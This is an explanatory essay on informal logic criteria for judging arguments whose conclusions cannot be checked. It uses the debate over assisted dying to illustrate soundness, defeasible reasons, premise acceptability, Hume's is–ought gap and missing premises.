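# Informal logic criteria for judging arguments whose conclusions cannot be verified

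## Judging an argument when its conclusion cannot be checked

Informal logic is the study of arguments that people make in ordinary language, for example in newspapers, courtrooms, hospitals and parliaments. An argument here is a set of premises that somebody offers as reasons for accepting a conclusion. Informal logicians want to tell strong arguments from weak ones with tools that people without training in mathematical logic can use.

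Some conclusions can be checked. If a neighbour argues that it will rain this afternoon, one can wait and see. If a mathematician argues that a theorem holds, other mathematicians or a computer can check the proof line by line. No comparable check exists for "the law should permit this". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) separates theoretical arguments, which support a verifiable claim, from practical ones, which justify a course of action and make up much of legal and political debate. Blair, in *Judging Arguments*, describes recommendations about what to do as sensible or ill-advised, wise or foolish, rather than true or false.

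Many philosophers would disagree with Blair and hold that moral conclusions are true or false like any others. But even if there is a moral truth about a law, two people who disagree about it have no agreed way to check their arguments against that truth. They could count complaints about the law for ten years, and the figures would be relevant, but they might still disagree about which figures counted as a failure. So they have to judge the arguments by their parts.

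### An argument about assisted dying

The dispute over assisted dying makes a good specimen, because the central argument is short and thoughtful people stand on both sides of it.

- Premise 1: Some terminally ill adults suffer in ways treatment cannot relieve.
- Premise 2: Some of them, competent and informed, ask for help to die.
- Conclusion: The law should permit doctors to help them.

"Competent" here has its medical and legal sense of being able to understand and weigh the decision. The inference is the step from the premises to the conclusion. Both premises describe the world, and a specialist in palliative care could defend or dispute them with case records, but no record could show in the same way that the law *should* do something.

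Opponents commonly raise three objections. The first is that once help to die is lawful, people who are frail, poor or dependent may ask for it because they feel they are a burden or because relatives pressure them. The second is that the rules will gradually widen from competent, terminally ill adults to people whom the original law excluded. The third is that a doctor's role is to heal and comfort, and that helping a patient die betrays that role. Opponents can raise all three without denying either premise, so they can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion.

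### Why soundness is a poor test here

Logic textbooks have long offered a simple standard for a good argument. An argument is deductively valid when its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. "All whales are mammals; all mammals breathe air; therefore all whales breathe air" is both valid and sound. Adding premises cannot make a valid argument invalid. If a conclusion follows from premises A and B, it still follows from A, B and any further premise D, a property that logicians call monotonicity.

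The argument about assisted dying is not valid. Someone can accept that some dying patients suffer beyond relief and ask for help, and still hold without contradiction that the law should refuse it for the sake of other patients. Most moral arguments, as people ordinarily state them, have this kind of gap.

An invalid argument can be repaired mechanically by adding a conditional premise that links its existing premises to its conclusion. In Blair's example, "It's going to rain, so you should take your raincoat" becomes valid if one adds "If it's going to rain, you should take your raincoat". The new premise may well be false, for instance if the person will be indoors all day. The same repair to the argument about assisted dying adds the premise that if some terminally ill adults suffer in ways treatment cannot relieve, and some of them, competent and informed, ask for help to die, then the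 law should permit doctors to help them. The argument is now valid, but once both sides have granted the two original premises, the new one is true if and only if the conclusion is. Anyone who rejects the conclusion will therefore reject the added premise, and showing that the repaired argument is sound is exactly as hard as showing that the law should permit the practice. A more general moral principle in its place would be more informative, though hardly less contentious.

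Johnson's *The Problem Of Truth For Theories Of Argument* (1998) collects other complaints about the demand for true premises. One is that truth becomes harder to establish as one moves away from science towards morals and politics. Charles Hamblin, a philosopher who wrote on fallacies, also objected that truth and validity are "onlookers' concepts" because they presuppose a God's-eye view of the dispute. The people inside a dispute lack that view and can rely only on what each can give the other reason to accept.

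Validity is also all or nothing. Govier's *Problems in Argument Analysis and Evaluation* discusses an argument by the economist John Kenneth Galbraith that people should not resign themselves to inflation. Galbraith wrote that inflation leads to social inequity and instability, makes contracts hard to arrange because future prices are uncertain, and causes difficulties in international trade. These reasons plainly give the conclusion some support, but it could still be false. The argument is therefore invalid in formal logic, which does not distinguish it from an argument based on tea leaves.

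Equating good arguments with sound ones also rules out good arguments on both sides of a question. A sound argument has a true conclusion, so an argument for permitting assisted dying and an argument for forbidding it cannot both be sound. Anyone who holds this view must therefore conclude, before reading the arguments, that at least one side has no good ones. Johnson regards this as fatal to soundness as a theory of argument, and the objection seems hard to answer.

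An argument can even be sound and worthless. "The law should permit it; therefore the law should permit it" is valid, and if the conclusion happens to be true, it is sound. (Johnson himself sets little store by this example, since he doubts that it is an argument in the first place.)

Some theorists still defend soundness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Leo Groarke for the view that deductive validity should remain the primary criterion of a correct argument. This approach has some merit, because writing out the missing premise shows two people exactly where they disagree, but it does not help them judge that premise. Johnson wants to keep truth as a requirement alongside acceptability, because theorists who reject truth go on using it. For example, they explain inconsistency by saying that two premises cannot be true together, and they test relevance by supposing a premise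 true and seeing what follows. He is probably right that they still use the term, but one can suppose that a premise is true without having any way to find out whether it is.

### Support that falls short of proof

The premises about assisted dying may support the conclusion even if they do not guarantee it. Support is defeasible when further information can cancel it. The term comes from the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that an exceptional circumstance can defeat the claim that a contract exists, even when the agreement meets the standard definition of one.

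Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, illustrates the idea with swans. A traveller who has seen many swans, all of them white, has a reason to believe that all swans are white. The traveller then sees a black swan in Australia. The conclusion is now known to be false, but every premise is still true, since each of the earlier swans really was white. This cannot happen with a valid argument, where rejecting the conclusion means rejecting a premise too.

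Pollock distinguishes two kinds of reason to give up a conclusion like this. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as the black swan. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion, without being evidence against the conclusion itself. Suppose an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white, and a reliable friend then warns that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert did make the report, and he may be right by accident, but his word is no longer a reason to believe it.

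Objections to assisted dying can rebut the conclusion or undercut the argument. If the rules would in time widen to cover people they ought to protect, that is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think the law should not permit the practice. Pressure on patients can also rebut the conclusion, but it can undercut the argument too. A request to die ordinarily counts in favour of granting it because it expresses what the patient wants. If investigators found that most of these requests came from patients whose families had pressed them, Premise 2 would remain true, because competent and informed patients would still be asking to die. But their requests would no longer show that they wanted to.

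A moral reason can also still count after it has been outweighed, whereas white swans give no support to "all swans are white" once a black one turns up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes somebody who has promised to meet a friend at a café and, on the way there, sees a child in a burning building. The reason to save the child outweighs the reason to keep the promise. For illustration, the entry gives them weights of 100 and 25 units, while noting that precise numbers are controversial. The promise still counts, and most people would feel that they owed the friend an explanation. If the friend had extorted the promise by threats, it might have been no reason at all, rather than an outweighed one.

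Philosophers call an ordinary promise a pro tanto reason, meaning that it has some weight but other reasons can outweigh it. The moral philosopher W. D. Ross introduced an older term, "prima facie", which still causes confusion. Shelly Kagan prefers "pro tanto" because such a reason has "genuine weight", whereas "prima facie" suggests something that may only look like a reason at first sight. He explains this in a passage of *The Limits of Morality* that the online course provider Sophia reproduces.

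The suffering in premise 1 is a pro tanto reason for changing the law. A legislator who voted no after concluding that the danger to other patients outweighed it would still have had a reason to vote yes. So the argument is not faulty merely because other considerations *could* outweigh its reasons, since the same is true of nearly every argument about what to do. Blair notes that, to be decisive, such an argument would need a further premise that its audience will find no overriding consideration on the other side, and that this premise would be difficult to defend. It is more useful to ask whether the opposing considerations actually do outweigh the reasons given, and by whose reckoning.

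### How informal logic arose

The logicians who created modern formal logic, including Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, were mainly interested in mathematical reasoning, and their systems suited it well. Problems arose when universities used those systems to teach everyday argument. One of the student exercises Govier reprints assumes that if a man is a father of ten, his face will show it, and that if his face gives him away, he can't fool anyone. It concludes that he either can't fool anyone or isn't a father of ten.

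Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) attacked the assumption that any significant argument can be put in purely formal, deductive terms. Toulmin thought that arguments resemble legal briefs more than mathematical proofs. Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970) revived the study of bad arguments and returned it to the context of dialogue, where one person puts a case and another questions it. Trudy Govier recounts that Howard Kahane's students asked him how logic could help them assess the speeches of Spiro Agnew, then the American vice president. Kahane realised that formal logic could offer little, and in 1971 he published a textbook full of American political examples. Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, at the University of Windsor in Ontario, wanted Canadian examples, so they wrote *Logical Self-Defense* (1977). The following year they held a symposium and founded a newsletter that became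 the journal *Informal Logic*. Govier's textbook, *A Practical Study of Argument*, came out in 1985 and has reached a seventh edition.

These writers shared a complaint about formal logic more than a doctrine. Puppo (2019), in *Informal Logic*, quotes the logician John Woods as saying that "most of the best of human reasoning is deductively invalid", so formal logics miss most of what informal logicians want to study.

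*Logical Self-Defense* introduced the replacement for soundness that caught on, which has three criteria. A premise is acceptable when it is reasonable to grant it without further argument. A premise is relevant when it gives the conclusion at least some support. The premises are sufficient when together they give enough support to accept the conclusion, which Govier calls "good grounds". An argument that meets all three criteria is cogent.

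These criteria adapt the standard of soundness by replacing truth with acceptability, and validity with relevance and sufficiency. Under them, an argument can be good without being conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* explains that a moral premise is judged acceptable to the extent that it is reasonable, so the reader need not first settle whether moral claims can be true. This still leaves open what makes a moral premise reasonable. Blair, in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, reports that theorists have widely adopted the criteria and criticised each of them, and concludes after thirty years of research that they keep a place "in much-modified roles". Other theorists have added tools, notably lists of critical questions for common types of argument and Johnson's requirement that an arguer deal with objections.

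### The argument, the arguing and the conclusion

People who call an argument good may be praising different things. Blair borrows a distinction from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe between an argument that someone makes and an argument that two people have. An argument that people have can be friendly, hostile or pig-headed. Those words do not fit an argument that someone makes, which gives strong or weak support. A campaigner might shout the argument about assisted dying through a megaphone and refuse to hear any reply. That would be bad conduct, but the two premises would support the conclusion just as well. There may not even be any conduct to judge. *The Concept of an Argument* points out that one can consider an argument for a policy even if nobody has ever used it.

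Success in persuading is also a feature of the act of arguing, separate from the quality of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research suggesting that people resist arguments against moral and political convictions they regard as part of who they are, though other researchers dispute the extent of this resistance. If the research is right, a cogent argument about assisted dying could fail to change any listener's mind.

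The quality of an argument is also distinct from the truth of its conclusion. Pollock's traveller had a good argument for a false conclusion before the trip to Australia. The argument "the law should permit doctors to help, because a popular actor thinks so" is poor whatever the right law may be, and a reader who favours assisted dying should be as willing to call it poor as one who opposes it.

This is easy to agree with and hard to do. Readers who judge moral arguments by whether they like the conclusion don't get corrected by events, as they would if they judged weather forecasts that way. They may sincerely find two premises sufficient that they would have found too weak to support the opposite conclusion. One rough check is to show the same reader a similar argument for the opposite law: some patients would ask to die only because they feel they are a burden; no procedure would catch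 every such case; therefore the law should forbid doctors to help. A reader who finds one of these inferences obviously strong enough and the other obviously too weak should be able to explain the difference.

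## When a premise may be accepted

Suppose a doctor tells a woman's family that she has less than six months to live and should therefore move to a hospice. Unknown to everyone, the hospital has swapped her scans with another patient's, and she will probably live for years.

Whether the doctor's premise is good enough to argue from depends on the standard. It is false, so it fails if premises must be true. The doctor has good evidence for it, so it passes if the arguer need only be justified in believing it. The woman's son refuses to believe it, so it fails with him if the audience has to accept it. But it passes if the test is what a reasonable person in his place would grant, since such a person would ordinarily take a competent doctor's word about a scan. (If the doctor had already misdiagnosed her twice, the family could reasonably ask for a second opinion, however good the evidence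 was this time.)

### Why many informal logicians gave up truth

Govier judges a premise by whether it is reasonable for the audience to accept it. *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy* (Allen, 2013) replies to her reasons for not requiring truth. Past scientists argued from many premises that scientists now reject, but they had good grounds for those premises at the time, so Govier thinks it unreasonable to say that none of their arguments was cogent. She also wants a standard that gives practical guidance, and a rule to use only true premises gives little guidance to someone who cannot tell which ones are true.

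Truth is not enough either, because a premise may be true when nobody has any reason to believe it. The philosopher David Hitchcock (1996), in *The Rise of Informal Logic*, gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved or refuted it when he wrote, so no mathematician could reasonably have used the conjecture or its denial as a premise, even though one of them had to be true.

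Allen thinks that someone who requires premises to be true can accept nearly all of this. On this view, the hospice argument was bad because its premise was false, but the doctor and the family did nothing wrong in finding it convincing. Practical guidance can come from a separate account of how to tell what is true. Allen adds that, intuitively, the claim that a suspect's fingerprints are on the murder weapon counts towards the suspect's guilt only if the fingerprints are there. A theory could therefore call an argument good only if its premises are true, and good relative to its audience only if the audience is justified in accepting them as true.

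The two verdicts are compatible, but a reader can seldom use both when judging an argument. Anyone justified in accepting a premise as true will also judge it true, so the truth requirement gives them nothing further to check. The truth requirement matters later, when somebody discovers that the scans were swapped, because it explains why the family should say that the argument was faulty all along.

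Johnson also wants to keep truth as a requirement for premises. He notes in *The Problem Of Truth For Theories Of Argument* that people naturally criticise a premise by saying that it is not true. And if arguing is a way of getting at the truth, it is hard to see how false premises would lead to it. But he acknowledges a difficult case, an appeal to help heal the earth that opens by saying that all major cities greeted 1998 with parties and fireworks. If Tokyo and Madrid held none, the premise is false, but a rational reader need not reject the whole appeal. According to Tindale (2003), Johnson also has to explain how one theory can require both truth and acceptability, which he calls the "Integration Problem".

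### What the parties accept

Hamblin moved further than Govier from requiring that premises be true. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) recounts how he found problems with judging arguments by truth, then by knowledge, and turned to what the parties accept. People often have to proceed on less than knowledge. One purpose of arguing is to convince somebody, which an arguer can do only from premises that person accepts. Hamblin's first rule is therefore "The premises must be accepted". *Four Critical Essays on Argumentation* quotes his reason for objecting to a God's-eye view, which is that if we try to adjudicate from outside, "we have no basis other than our own on which to do so".

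An obvious problem with Hamblin's rule is that people can be gullible. A dying man may believe a salesman who tells him that a herbal tea cures cancer. The salesman's premise then meets the rule, although the man has no good reason to believe it. Hamblin allowed that such an argument might be bad by the standard of truth, and claimed only that it was good in another, more practical sense. His position is consistent, but it does not protect the man. For this kind of reason, *The Social Epistemology of Argument* distinguishes acceptance, which is what people believe, from acceptability, which is what they ought to grant.

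Johnson and Blair once proposed that a premise is acceptable if ideal discussion partners would grant it. These partners are knowledgeable, reflective, open and skilled in argument. Hitchcock thinks that anyone who sees rational persuasion as the purpose of argument should require both that the audience has good reason to accept the premise and that the audience either already accepts it or comes to accept it through the argument.

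Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, reports that Blair later came to see the dispute over whether premises must be true or accepted as a disagreement about what arguments are for. On his account, people who favour acceptance are thinking of arguments that aim to change somebody's mind, while people who favour truth are thinking of arguments that aim to justify a belief or a decision. Blair regards both uses as legitimate, and adds that the test varies with how much it matters to be right and with the setting. In a private quarrel, a premise may need no defence until the other person challenges it, whereas a scholar has to defend a premise that has been challenged by a referee or in the accessible literature. Blair concluded that acceptability has some content but is "largely a place holder".

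A campaigner who wants one legislator's vote on assisted dying can start from whatever that legislator believes. But showing that the law would be justified requires premises supported by good reasons, whether or not the legislator believes them.

### Conditions for accepting and rejecting a premise

Govier's textbook gives more help with particular cases. As Allen sets out her list, a premise is acceptable if any one of these conditions holds:

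- A cogent sub-argument, meaning a smaller argument inside the main one, supports it.
- The arguer or somebody else has supported it elsewhere, and the arguer notes this.
- It is knowable a priori, that is, by reasoning alone.
- It is common knowledge.
- A reliable witness vouches for it, the claim is not implausible, and it goes no further than experience.
- A proper authority supports it.

A reader may accept a premise on an expert's authority only if the expert is credible in the context, the claim falls within the expert's specialism, that specialism is a genuine area of knowledge, and the experts in it agree about the claim. A reader can also accept a premise provisionally, for the sake of argument, but then the conclusion is provisional too.

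A premise is unacceptable if common knowledge, reasoning or reliable testimony refutes it, or if it is too vague for anyone to say what evidence would support it. Premises that contradict one another are unacceptable together. A premise is also unacceptable if it begs the question, meaning that nobody would have reason to accept it without already accepting the conclusion. In a debate about assisted dying, "the law should permit doctors to help, because dying patients are entitled to lawful help" begs the question. So does "the law should forbid it, because it would be murder", if "murder" means a killing that the law ought to forbid.

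A sound argument can still beg the question, but Hamblin's other standards rule this out, as teaching notes from McMaster University explain. His standard based on knowledge requires that the conclusion be in doubt without the argument, and the one based on acceptance requires that the audience not already accept the conclusion. Allen adds that a person may have a separate reason for a premise that looks circular. An arguer accused of begging the question can therefore respond by giving that reason.

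### Presumption and the cost of a mistake

Every argument has some premises that no further argument supports. In *Acceptable Premises*, the philosopher James Freeman argues that a challenger, meaning anyone who is testing the argument, should accept such a premise when there is a presumption in its favour. *On the Normativity of Presumptions* (2022) gives Richard Whately's classic definition of a presumption as a supposition that "must stand good until some sufficient reason is adduced against it". The challenger must therefore concede the premise or argue against it. If there is no presumption, the arguer bears the burden of proof and must supply evidence.

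For Freeman, the presumption comes from the source of the belief. Eyesight and memory, for example, serve to produce true beliefs, and they are reliable when they work properly in suitable conditions. The challenger may accept a premise without proving all this, as long as they have good evidence for it and know of none against it.

The challenger must also consider the consequences of a mistake. Freeman (2002) compares two cases in *The Pragmatic Dimension Of Premise Acceptability*. A man in bed thinks he has heard his clock tick at the hour when he usually gets up. If he is wrong, he loses a little sleep, so he need not check his watch. A juror in a capital trial has heard one eyewitness say that Jones stabbed Smith. If the witness is wrong, an innocent person may die, so the juror should want more evidence.

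Freeman takes the general rule from D. S. Clarke: a premise is acceptable only if getting more evidence has a higher expected cost than acting on the premise and being mistaken. Expected cost is the badness of an outcome multiplied by its probability, although Freeman thinks rough estimates will do. Two independent witnesses may be enough, because they are unlikely to both be wrong and finding a third might not be worth the trouble. The rule is only a necessary condition, so a groundless premise does not become acceptable just because believing it is harmless.

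Blair doubts that there are any general rules about the burden of proof, because it varies so much from one situation to another. Freeman's rule holds up fairly well against this doubt because it accounts for some of the variation. But applying the rule requires judging which outcomes are bad and how bad they are.

### Where moral premises come from

Freeman counts moral intuition among the sources that can create a presumption. In *The Place of Informal Logic in Philosophy* he relies on W. D. Ross, who held that making a promise gives the other person a moral claim on us, and that this is as self-evident as anything can be. Freeman adds that someone who knows an action would keep a promise, and knows of nothing against it and no reason to look further, is justified in believing that the action is a duty. When duties conflict, a person who weighs them conscientiously can be justified in the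 judgment they reach.

A presumption in favour of what seems evident works better for promises than for assisted dying. One careful person may find it evident that refusing a dying patient who begs for help is cruel, while another may find it just as evident that a doctor must never intentionally end a life. Each can start with that presumption, but learning that a thoughtful person disagrees gives them at least some reason for doubt. If they disagreed about something they could see, they could settle the matter by measuring it. They can test moral intuitions by comparing cases and looking for inconsistencies, but the comparison relies on further intuitions. An intuition can therefore make a premise acceptable to people who share it and know of no good reason against it. For everyone else, it is evidence only of how things seem to someone, and an arguer who wants to establish more than that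 has to give reasons.

A widely shared principle, such as "pointless suffering is bad", is a safer starting premise because few people will ask for a defence of it. But Johnson objects that a claim is not true just because many people believe it, and he thinks that a theory that does not require true premises cannot explain why appeals to popularity are fallacious. He is right about theories that require only that premises be accepted, but Govier can still say that popularity is often a poor reason for a moral belief. People can also easily overestimate how widely a principle is shared. *Accepting Premises And Systems Of Belief* (2006) describes a line of thought on which even common knowledge is not widely shared.

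Suppose a medical association's code forbids doctors to help patients die, and an opponent cites it. The code is good evidence of what the association has decided, but it is weaker as an appeal to authority on the moral question, judged by Govier's conditions. Medicine is a genuine area of knowledge, but whether the law should permit the practice is not a question within medicine alone, and doctors may disagree about it. The code may have more force for the association's members, because if they promised to follow it, Ross's principle gives them a reason to do so. A legislator made no such promise, and the association could change the code if the law changed.

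### The charge of relativism

If acceptability depends on the audience, any premise a community already believes may seem to meet the criterion. Govier partly concedes this. *Humanist Principles Underlying Philosophy of Argument* quotes her as saying that the move from truth to acceptability allows that "justification itself is relative to time, place, and background beliefs".

Part of the charge comes from confusing justification with truth. Justification can be relative to evidence without truth being relative to anything. The family in the hospice case was justified in believing the prognosis even though it was false, and nobody would say it was "true for them".

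A community can also accept premises that its own evidence refutes. For example, the members of a nineteenth-century assembly debating votes for women might all take it as common knowledge that women cannot reason about politics. If they have read political writing by women and heard women argue, the premise is unacceptable even by their own evidence. Many ugly moral arguments depend on factual premises like this one.

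The charge is harder to answer when the premise is purely moral. If the members hold that a wife ought to obey her husband, and apply the principle consistently, there may be no overlooked fact that refutes it. A similar problem arises for theories that let each field set its own standards, because astrologers could then certify astrology. Blair responds that a field's standards must themselves withstand argument. Hitchcock defends this response and adds that the standards used to judge them should be common to different communities. Blair was writing about how much support a conclusion needs, but the idea also applies to premises. The assembly would have to defend its principle to outsiders, including wives, and could not simply cite its own agreement.

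This reply rules out communities that refuse to listen, but it does not guarantee that everyone who listens will agree. Where they disagree, a reader who calls a moral premise acceptable should say who it is acceptable to.

### Testing the premises about assisted dying

The first premise was that some terminally ill adults suffer in ways treatment cannot relieve. Because the premise is only about some adults, a modest number of well-documented cases would establish it, without any estimate of how common they are. Patients can testify to their own suffering, but establishing that treatment could not relieve it usually takes palliative specialists who know what doctors tried and what else was possible. If a patient suffered in a hospital with no such specialists, we can conclude only that treatment did not help there.

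The premise is also vague about whether relief includes sedating dying patients until they are unconscious, which doctors can do for some patients. An opponent may count that as relief. The supporter can fix this by saying "cannot relieve while the patient remains conscious", and specialists would then know what evidence to look for.

The second premise was that some of these patients, competent and informed, ask for help to die. The evidence has to concern the same patients, because separate surveys showing that some dying people ask for help and that some suffer beyond relief would not show that the groups overlap. The patient's own words establish the request. Establishing that the patient was competent and informed would take a clinician's assessment of whether they could understand and weigh the decision, including a check for depression, and a record of what the doctors had explained.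 A request repeated over several weeks would be better evidence of a settled wish than one made on a bad night.

Under Freeman's rule, the number of such cases a legislator should demand depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A law based on false premises could lead to the deaths of people who were not competent or whom better care would have helped, so a few anecdotes are not enough. But Freeman also counts lost benefits among the drawbacks of seeking evidence, and if the premises are true, patients will go on suffering while legislators wait for another study. A legislator who thinks a wrongful death is far worse than months of unrelieved pain will ask for more evidence than one who thinks the two are closer. Two legislators with the same case files may therefore disagree about whether a factual premise is acceptable, partly because they disagree about values.

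Suppose the supporter, pressed for a moral principle, adds that competent adults may decide how they die. This could mean that they may refuse treatment even when refusal will kill them. Many opponents will grant that, but it does not cover a doctor's help. The principle could also mean that they may have the help of any willing doctor. This reading leads much more directly to the conclusion, so an opponent will not grant it without argument. If the supporter's only reason for it is that the law ought to permit such help, the argument begs the question.

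The stronger reading also covers healthy thirty-year-olds. A supporter who wants a law only for the terminally ill must either narrow the principle and explain the restriction, or accept that the principle covers more people than the law would.

The supporter might offer the sub-argument that a patient may already choose death by having a ventilator switched off, and that choosing it by taking a prescribed drug is not different in any way that matters. This reason does not presuppose the conclusion, so the argument no longer begs the question. Many opponents will answer that allowing a disease to kill is different from supplying the means of death, and the supporter must then defend the claim that the difference does not matter.

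## Hidden moral premises and the gap between is and ought

As first stated, the argument about assisted dying had two factual premises and no moral one, yet its conclusion was about what the law should do. David Hume complained about this kind of step in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He observed that writers on morality begin with claims about God or human affairs, all joined by "is" and "is not", and then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not". Because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", Hume wanted these writers to explain how they could deduce it from premises so different in kind. Gillian Russell quotes the passage in full in *How to Prove Hume's Law*.

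Philosophers now use the name Hume's Law for the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, meaning one about what ought to be. If the thesis is right, a supporter of assisted dying could cite the number of patients, the severity of their pain and the results of similar laws abroad, and these facts alone would still not entail that the law should permit assisted dying.

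### A counterexample about tea

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior argued that Hume's Law, taken literally, is false. Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, gives a simplified version of Prior's argument. It starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England. An "either-or" statement is true when at least one of its halves is true, so the premise entails that either the English commonly drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

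If this "either-or" statement is normative, a descriptive premise has entailed a normative conclusion, and Hume's Law is false. If it is descriptive, we can combine it with the descriptive premise that tea-drinking is *not* common in England. Together they entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly normative, so Hume's Law is false in this case too.

Nobody could establish a real duty this way. The "either-or" statement does not require anyone to do anything. To use it as a premise in the second argument, we would need a moral reason to believe it, since the other premise denies that tea is popular and so rules out tea's popularity as a reason. But Prior's argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep Hume's Law has to state it more carefully.

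### What the barrier theorems prove

Charles Pigden, Gerhard Schurz and Gillian Russell have each proved a version of Hume's Law that survives Prior's examples.

Pigden's 1989 proof relies on the old idea that logic cannot get more out of premises than they already contain. He proved that if a non-logical expression occurs in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, it can be replaced with any other expression of the same grammatical type and the argument will still be valid. Prior's argument about tea-drinking therefore remains valid if its conclusion is changed to "either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". This shows that the moral content of Prior's original conclusion contributes nothing to the argument's validity. The theorem also applies to non-moral terms, so premises that never mention hedgehogs yield no substantive conclusions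 about hedgehogs. It assumes that "ought" is not a logical word like "not" or "all", but logicians who study the logic of obligation often treat it as one.

Schurz (1997) treated "ought" as a logical word and proved that if descriptive premises entail a conclusion containing "ought", the entailment still holds when the predicates that fall under the "ought" are replaced with any others. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, gives the example that facts that yielded a conclusion about a duty to smite the godless would yield a parallel conclusion about smiting the godly, so they could never establish that anyone ought to do one thing rather than another. The result holds only for logics without "bridge principles", axioms linking what is the case to what ought to be.

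Russell's theorem concerns models, each containing a set of possible worlds. One is the actual world, and some are ideal. "Doctors ought to relieve pain" is true in a model if doctors relieve pain in all its ideal worlds. Russell counts a sentence as normative if, in some model, changing only which worlds are ideal can turn it from true to false. The theorem is that non-normative premises never entail a normative conclusion, unless the premises guarantee that the conclusion stays true whichever worlds are ideal.

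Suppose the exception does not apply. Then there is a model in which the premises are true and some new choice of ideal worlds makes the conclusion false. The premises stay true under the new choice because they are non-normative, so the argument has true premises and a false conclusion and is therefore invalid.

Prior's first argument falls under the exception, because once tea-drinking is common, the "either-or" statement is true whatever the ideal worlds are like. In his second argument the premises are jointly normative, so the theorem does not rule out the inference. The exception also covers a more serious example that George Mavrodes published in 1964. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, the fact that a doctor cannot cure a patient entails that it is not the case that the doctor ought to, so a fact can rule out a supposed duty without any moral premise.

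People sometimes take Hume's Law to show that moral claims are not factual, or are neither true nor false. Pigden points out that Russell's proof does not support this. Russell proves in the same way that premises about the past do not entail conclusions about the future, and nobody infers that claims about the future cannot be true. Another barrier is that particular premises do not entail universal conclusions, but white swans are still evidence that all swans are white. Facts may likewise support a moral conclusion without entailing it.

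### Searle's promise

The theorems concern logical form, and some inferences depend on what words mean. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is not valid by its form alone, but anyone who understands the word "bachelor" has to accept it. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried to reach a duty in a similar way:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
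2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones took on an obligation to pay.
4. Jones has an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

To get from 1 to 2, Searle adds a fact about English, that saying these words under certain conditions is making a promise. He also adds the factual premise that the conditions held, for instance that Jones was speaking seriously and was not hypnotised or acting in a play. 3 follows from 2 by definition, because to promise is to take on an obligation. The last two steps need the premise that other things are equal, meaning that nothing has cancelled or overridden the obligation. Searle maintains that none of these additions has to be a moral premise.

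James and Judith Thomson objected that "other things are equal" is a hidden moral premise. Saying that nothing overrides Jones's debt involves judging, for example, that he has no destitute relative who needs the money more. Searle avoided this premise by moving the phrase into the conclusion, so that it reads "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay." Pigden agrees that such a qualified conclusion could still be a moral one.

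R. M. Hare's objection is harder to avoid. He compared promising to a game, and on this view Searle's facts show only that Jones ought to pay according to the rules of the game. Pigden supports Hare with the example of William Godwin, who argued in 1793 that promises create no duties. Godwin reasoned that we should do a right act whether or not we promised to, and that promising to do a wrong act does not make it right. His view is eccentric, but he understood what a promise was, whereas someone who thought bachelors could have wives would not understand what a bachelor was.

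Pigden adds a parallel from duelling. The Duke of Wellington, while prime minister, challenged the Earl of Winchelsea to a duel over a public insult. By the rules of duelling, Winchelsea ought to have apologised or fought. Someone can know those rules and still think nobody ought to fight duels.

Searle replied to this kind of case that obligations require consent, which Winchelsea had not given. Pigden answers that people have often recognised duties they never agreed to, such as those to their parents. And even if consent is necessary, it does not seem to be enough. Two men who join a duelling club consent to its rules, but whether they ought to shoot at each other is still an open question. So Searle needs a further premise, that people morally ought to follow the rules of promising. Nearly everyone believes this, which is probably why it is easy to overlook.

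The same thing can happen with the word "doctor". An opponent of assisted dying may say that doctors are by definition healers, so they ought not to help patients die. A supporter may say that a doctor's job is by definition to relieve suffering. Each has at most described the rules of a profession and still needs a moral premise about whether the law should uphold those rules.

### Supplying the missing premise

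Logicians traditionally call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Aristotle's example was the argument that Doreius had won at the Olympics, so he had won a contest with a crown as the prize. Everybody knew that Olympic winners received crowns, so the speaker did not have to say so. Hitchcock reports in *The Problem of Missing Premisses* that such gaps are common. The conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of the arguments he sampled from scholarly books and 7.7% of those from radio phone-ins.

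An evaluator can fill a gap with the weakest premise that makes the argument valid, which is the conditional "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion". This is safe because it attributes nothing to the arguer beyond their existing commitments. But judging the conditional is no easier than judging the original inference, as with the repaired argument about assisted dying.

A general principle is more useful because one can test it on other cases. Hitchcock finds one by writing down the bare conditional and putting a variable in place of an expression that occurs in both halves. "If Doreius has won at the Olympics, then Doreius has won a crowned contest" becomes "anyone who has won at the Olympics has won a crowned contest". He calls the result a covering generalization.

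Most arguments have several possible covering generalizations. Hitchcock discusses the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is already legal. The argument could assume that anything no more dangerous than a second thing should have the same legal status. Hitchcock's counterexample is driving, which he says is no more dangerous than cycling. Cycling needs no licence, but nobody would agree that driving should need none either. This counterexample seems unfair because the speaker was talking about drugs. A better candidate is that any recreational drug no more dangerous than a legal one should be legal. In 1985, Hitchcock proposed choosing the most general principle that is plausible in the context.

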